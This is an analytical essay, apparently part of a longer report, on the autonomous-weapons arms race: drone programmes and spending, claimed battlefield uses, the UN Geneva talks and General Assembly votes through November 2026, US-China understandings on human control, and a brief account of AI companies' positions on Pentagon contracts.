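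The accused state could clear itself by letting inspectors in, if the secrets they might see were not too valuable. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, which would stop a cheat from delaying indefinitely. But in the example without hardware limits, State A could convert half its fleet in two and a half days, so even a few days to investigate would be too long.

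## How states have acted on autonomous weapons so far

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Over the same period, several of them have bought more and more drones and had the drones do more without an operator.

### Programmes and spending

Published figures measure the competition in drones much better than the competition in autonomy. The Pentagon's request for about $54 billion in 2027 covers unmanned systems of all kinds and defences against them. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, which is between Wallace's rates for normal growth and for an arms race. But China publishes no separate figure for autonomous weapons, so its spending on them could be growing far faster.

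Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones in the previous year. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, more than 26 times the number of small drones the Pentagon now plans to buy each year. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate these figures, and people still pilot most of the drones.

American officials justify these programmes by pointing to their rivals. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, presented a plan for thousands of autonomous systems as a way to counter China's advantage in numbers. Pete Hegseth justified his 2025 order to speed up drone purchases partly by citing the millions of cheap drones that adversaries made each year. Ukraine's reason is that the Russian army is on its territory. Its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the UN General Assembly in September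 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history, and asked for global rules on AI in weapons.

Russia gives a different reason. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm that war does to civilians, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state that wants the weapons for these advantages, and not just to match a rival, has little reason to reduce its arsenal when a rival does. However, public statements are weak evidence of which motive is stronger, because naming China helps the Pentagon get money from Congress and a humanitarian argument helps Russia resist new law.

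### Confirmed and claimed uses

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, said that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. But ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that neither organisation had confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The ICRC's advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, calls them "already a reality". Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) claims that armies are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine.

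These statements are less contradictory than they seem, because an army can deploy a drone with an autonomous mode even if outsiders cannot show that it used the mode in a particular attack. Anews notes that public information does not always reveal how much a human was involved. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claim that drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, and adds that there has been no widespread rollout.

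In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was among the weapons used to hunt retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and that its makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any particular Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said an operator had to order each attack. The report is therefore good evidence that the drone was in Libya, but much weaker evidence of what it did there.

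In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Its description of the hardware is fairly credible because Ukrainian technicians could examine wreckage. But a powerful processor in a crashed drone shows only that the drone could have run software that selects targets. Ukraine also gains sympathy and aid if its enemy's weapons seem more advanced.

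More is known about software that takes over only at the end of a flight. The American company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. An operator marks a target on the screen, and the kit then steers the drone into it even if the signal fails. A drone used this way is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because a person has chosen the target. To become autonomous, it would need only added software that picks the target.

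Many accounts of autonomous warfare also include AI systems that propose targets to human staff. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, states that Israel and the United States have used these systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Several teams probably worked at once, so each may have had much longer than that to consider a target. The pace is a reason to ask how closely people checked the proposals, but it does not make the missiles autonomous weapons.

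### Why war pushes armies towards autonomy

A small drone is most likely to lose its link near the end of its flight, when it drops low and comes close to the enemy's jammers. Guidance kits solve this problem by letting the operator choose the target while the link still works. Some armies instead control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which requires no autonomy. A cap at level 5 would allow both methods. The cap becomes a serious handicap only if jamming begins before the operator can see a target, because the drone must then choose one itself or waste the flight.

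Armies also run short of trained operators. If an army has 100 operators and each attack takes 20 minutes of an operator's time, they can carry out 300 attacks an hour. If the drones fly themselves to the area and an operator needs only two minutes to examine and approve a target, the same 100 people can carry out 3,000. An army that used 4.5 million drones a year would launch only about 510 an hour on average. In this example, automatic flight relieves the shortage while operators still approve every target, except perhaps during the heaviest attacks.

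Jamming is therefore the stronger argument against a cap, and that argument grows stronger as jammers improve. A cap would have the best chance if the rivals agreed on it before either organised its forces around weapons that work without a link to an operator. Russia and Ukraine are probably past that point, but the United States and China may not be.

### The Geneva talks from 2014 to 2025

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. Even if each member had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the rest, a proposal would pass about 28 per cent of the time. In practice, the objections come from a few governments that have invested heavily in autonomous weapons, which makes the objections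 easier to predict but harder to overcome.

Members held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The group later adopted 11 guiding principles. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, a majority of members wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for blocking the negotiations. The United States instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. The members settled on ten more days of talks in 2022.

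In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 states in favour of new law on autonomous weapons. China was one of them, but it wanted to ban only their use. Such a ban would do little to slow an arms race, because two rivals could obey it and still have the weapons ready to use on the first day of a war.

In 2023 the members gave the experts a more precise task. According to the convention's official report, the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The last phrase allowed opponents of a treaty to take part without conceding that there would be one. Over the next three years the group met formally for 30 days and worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

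Disputes over procedure could stop the work as effectively as disputes over substance. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the members' annual meeting unless they restricted observers, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The members had to meet informally. Still, in September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Stop Killer Robots put the number of such states at more than 70 by August 2026.

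### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report describes the weapons, says that international humanitarian law (the rules on how states may fight) applies to them, and requires "control and human judgment". It also covers precautions during a weapon's life and responsibility for what the weapon does.

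The CCW Group of Governmental Experts spent years drafting a description of autonomous weapons. Its September 2025 draft described one as a weapon that could "select and engage" a target without human intervention. By December, its *Rolling Text* (2025) had changed the phrase to "identify, select, and engage". The added word could narrow the scope, since a state might claim that a weapon wasn't covered if a person had identified the target. The December draft limited this by adding that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, for example by telling it to look for tanks.

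On the last day, the chair put on record how members should understand the final wording. According to a UN transcript, he said the test is what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The Altius drone would probably meet this test, even if an operator approves each attack. Testing for capability is useful for arms control because an inspector may be able to establish what a machine can do, while a state can quickly change its operating procedure.

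The chair also addressed groups of targets. A weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation themselves, but it falls inside if they name only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack. This is clearer than the Pentagon's directive, although it does not settle what happens when the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

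The wording on human control is looser than a cap at level 5. Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. Türkiye declared that the text creates no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. A state could accept all this and still field a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it.

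The chair removed a good deal of text to reach consensus. On 3 September he explained that he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other matters. Armenia regretted that the text did not address the transfer of autonomous weapons to other countries. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

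Manufacturing matters more for arms reduction than anything else the group discussed. Humanitarian law requires attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't limit how many weapons each side has. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data, which inspectors would probably need to see to check a limit on software.

The report makes a later agreement easier in one respect, because it contains a description of these weapons that both the United States and Russia accepted. Any limit needs a common description, and the two had never before agreed on one. The American delegate said it had "long eluded us". But the group wrote the description for a discussion of humanitarian law, and Türkiye accepted it only as descriptive. States might read the same wording less generously if it determined how many drones each had to scrap.

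### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty can win votes there that they cannot win in Geneva. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
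| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | – | – |

Support has barely changed since 2023, but the texts have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution, which 164 states supported, stressed an urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked the Geneva group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews.

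UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, and the vote of a state with no drone industry counts the same as that of the United States. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Russia voted against the 2023 resolution because it saw the text as an attempt to undermine the Geneva expert group. The votes are strong evidence that most governments want rules, but almost no evidence about whether the main producers would reduce their arsenals.

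### The Review Conference of November 2026

Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. In a joint appeal, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a new protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

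The states with the largest programmes had made their positions fairly clear by then.

| State or group | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Work out how existing law applies, exchange information voluntarily, no commitment to binding rules |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to control its weapons |
| Israel | Against binding rules |
| China | Open to a protocol if all members agree |
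| India | More discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
| The seven sponsors | Negotiate binding rules now |

Russia spent much of the week raising procedural objections. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that these forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian said the Americans, by contrast, looked for wording that everyone could accept. The conference never formally reviewed the convention, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of non-member states.

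The talks ended early on 21 November. The members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, again by consensus. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. It may be a binding protocol or only a statement of good practice.

Sources differ on how many states had wanted more. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 favoured binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95. Antena 3's account is harder to interpret because it describes European and NATO states, as well as China, Iran and Ukraine, as supporting a protocol or being open to one, but then lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among those that preferred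 a non-binding text. France had said at September's preparatory meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so it may have objected to the timing or to a fully binding form.

Ukraine's openness is notable because it needs these weapons more urgently than almost any other state. A rule that also bound Russia could benefit Ukraine more than the freedom to use autonomous weapons without limit. But a government risks little by expressing support when it knows that Russia will block the result. The same is true of China, which has never had to show what it would give up.

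Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International thought the members had only pushed "the can down the road". Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not succeed where the experts had failed. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument, not only its elements. But it keeps the consensus rule, so the governments that objected in November can object again in 2028.

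Supporters of a treaty could agree on stronger rules much faster if they left Geneva and negotiated in the General Assembly or in an independent process like the one that produced the Mine Ban Convention. South Africa wants a binding treaty but cautioned against moving the talks, and India and South Korea warned against a second set of rules. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would oblige its members to give up weapons that their most likely enemies kept. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states found that position intolerable with landmines.

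The record in Geneva is evidence against a general ban in the near future. It is weaker evidence about whether rivals would agree to mutual reductions, because nobody there has proposed any. The United States and Russia rejected a humanitarian treaty that would have bound 128 states, with no schedule of cuts and no inspections. A government might refuse such a treaty and still accept a ceiling on large autonomous aircraft if its main rival accepted the same ceiling. But its refusal gives no reason to expect that it would accept a stricter agreement.

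### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, the leaders of the two largest military powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to change its forces. It had no means of verification and did not mention drones.

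A year later the United States voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Russia, Britain and France also voted against it. The vote does not prove that the United States had changed its mind about human control, because the resolution also covered communication systems and looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which none of these governments accepts as a near-term aim. But it illustrates that a nuclear power can more easily affirm a principle with one rival than accept a general demand from countries without nuclear weapons.

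In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the American government announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). If a software fault sent a drone across a border, a quick explanation through such a channel might prevent the first mistaken retaliation in a tit-for-tat exchange. But the other side would have to believe the explanation, even though a state that had attacked on purpose would offer the same one.

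Trump and Xi met again in November, during the week of the Geneva conference. Afterwards, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions, but it does not appear in any written statement. American diplomats in Geneva mentioned that the two leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3, but the United States still did not commit to a binding treaty.

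"Human involvement" could mean that an operator approves every attack, or only that an officer decides to launch a swarm and lets it find its own targets. The United States could hold to the first reading while China adopted the second, and each could believe it was keeping its word. The pledges Bush and Gorbachev exchanged in 1991 were clearer because each leader publicly listed the types of warhead he would withdraw or destroy.

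Under these understandings, both governments can currently keep all their weapons and buy as many autonomous ones as they like. The 2024 statement and Bessent's account concern who makes a decision, and the dialogue and the incident channel concern communication. The understandings may make an accidental war less likely, and regular meetings would give negotiators a place to propose reductions.

### A test of restraint among companies

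AI companies have faced a smaller version of the same problem. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic still refused, it labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours, though it said that the contract kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic lost a customer, and the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. In September, OpenAI did follow Anthropic's lead on a different matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same,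 as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. OpenAI could match that promise without losing a contract, and both companies were under public pressure after a summer of accidents with their models. Neither promise concerns weapons, and companies can appeal to courts and regulators that rival states do not have.
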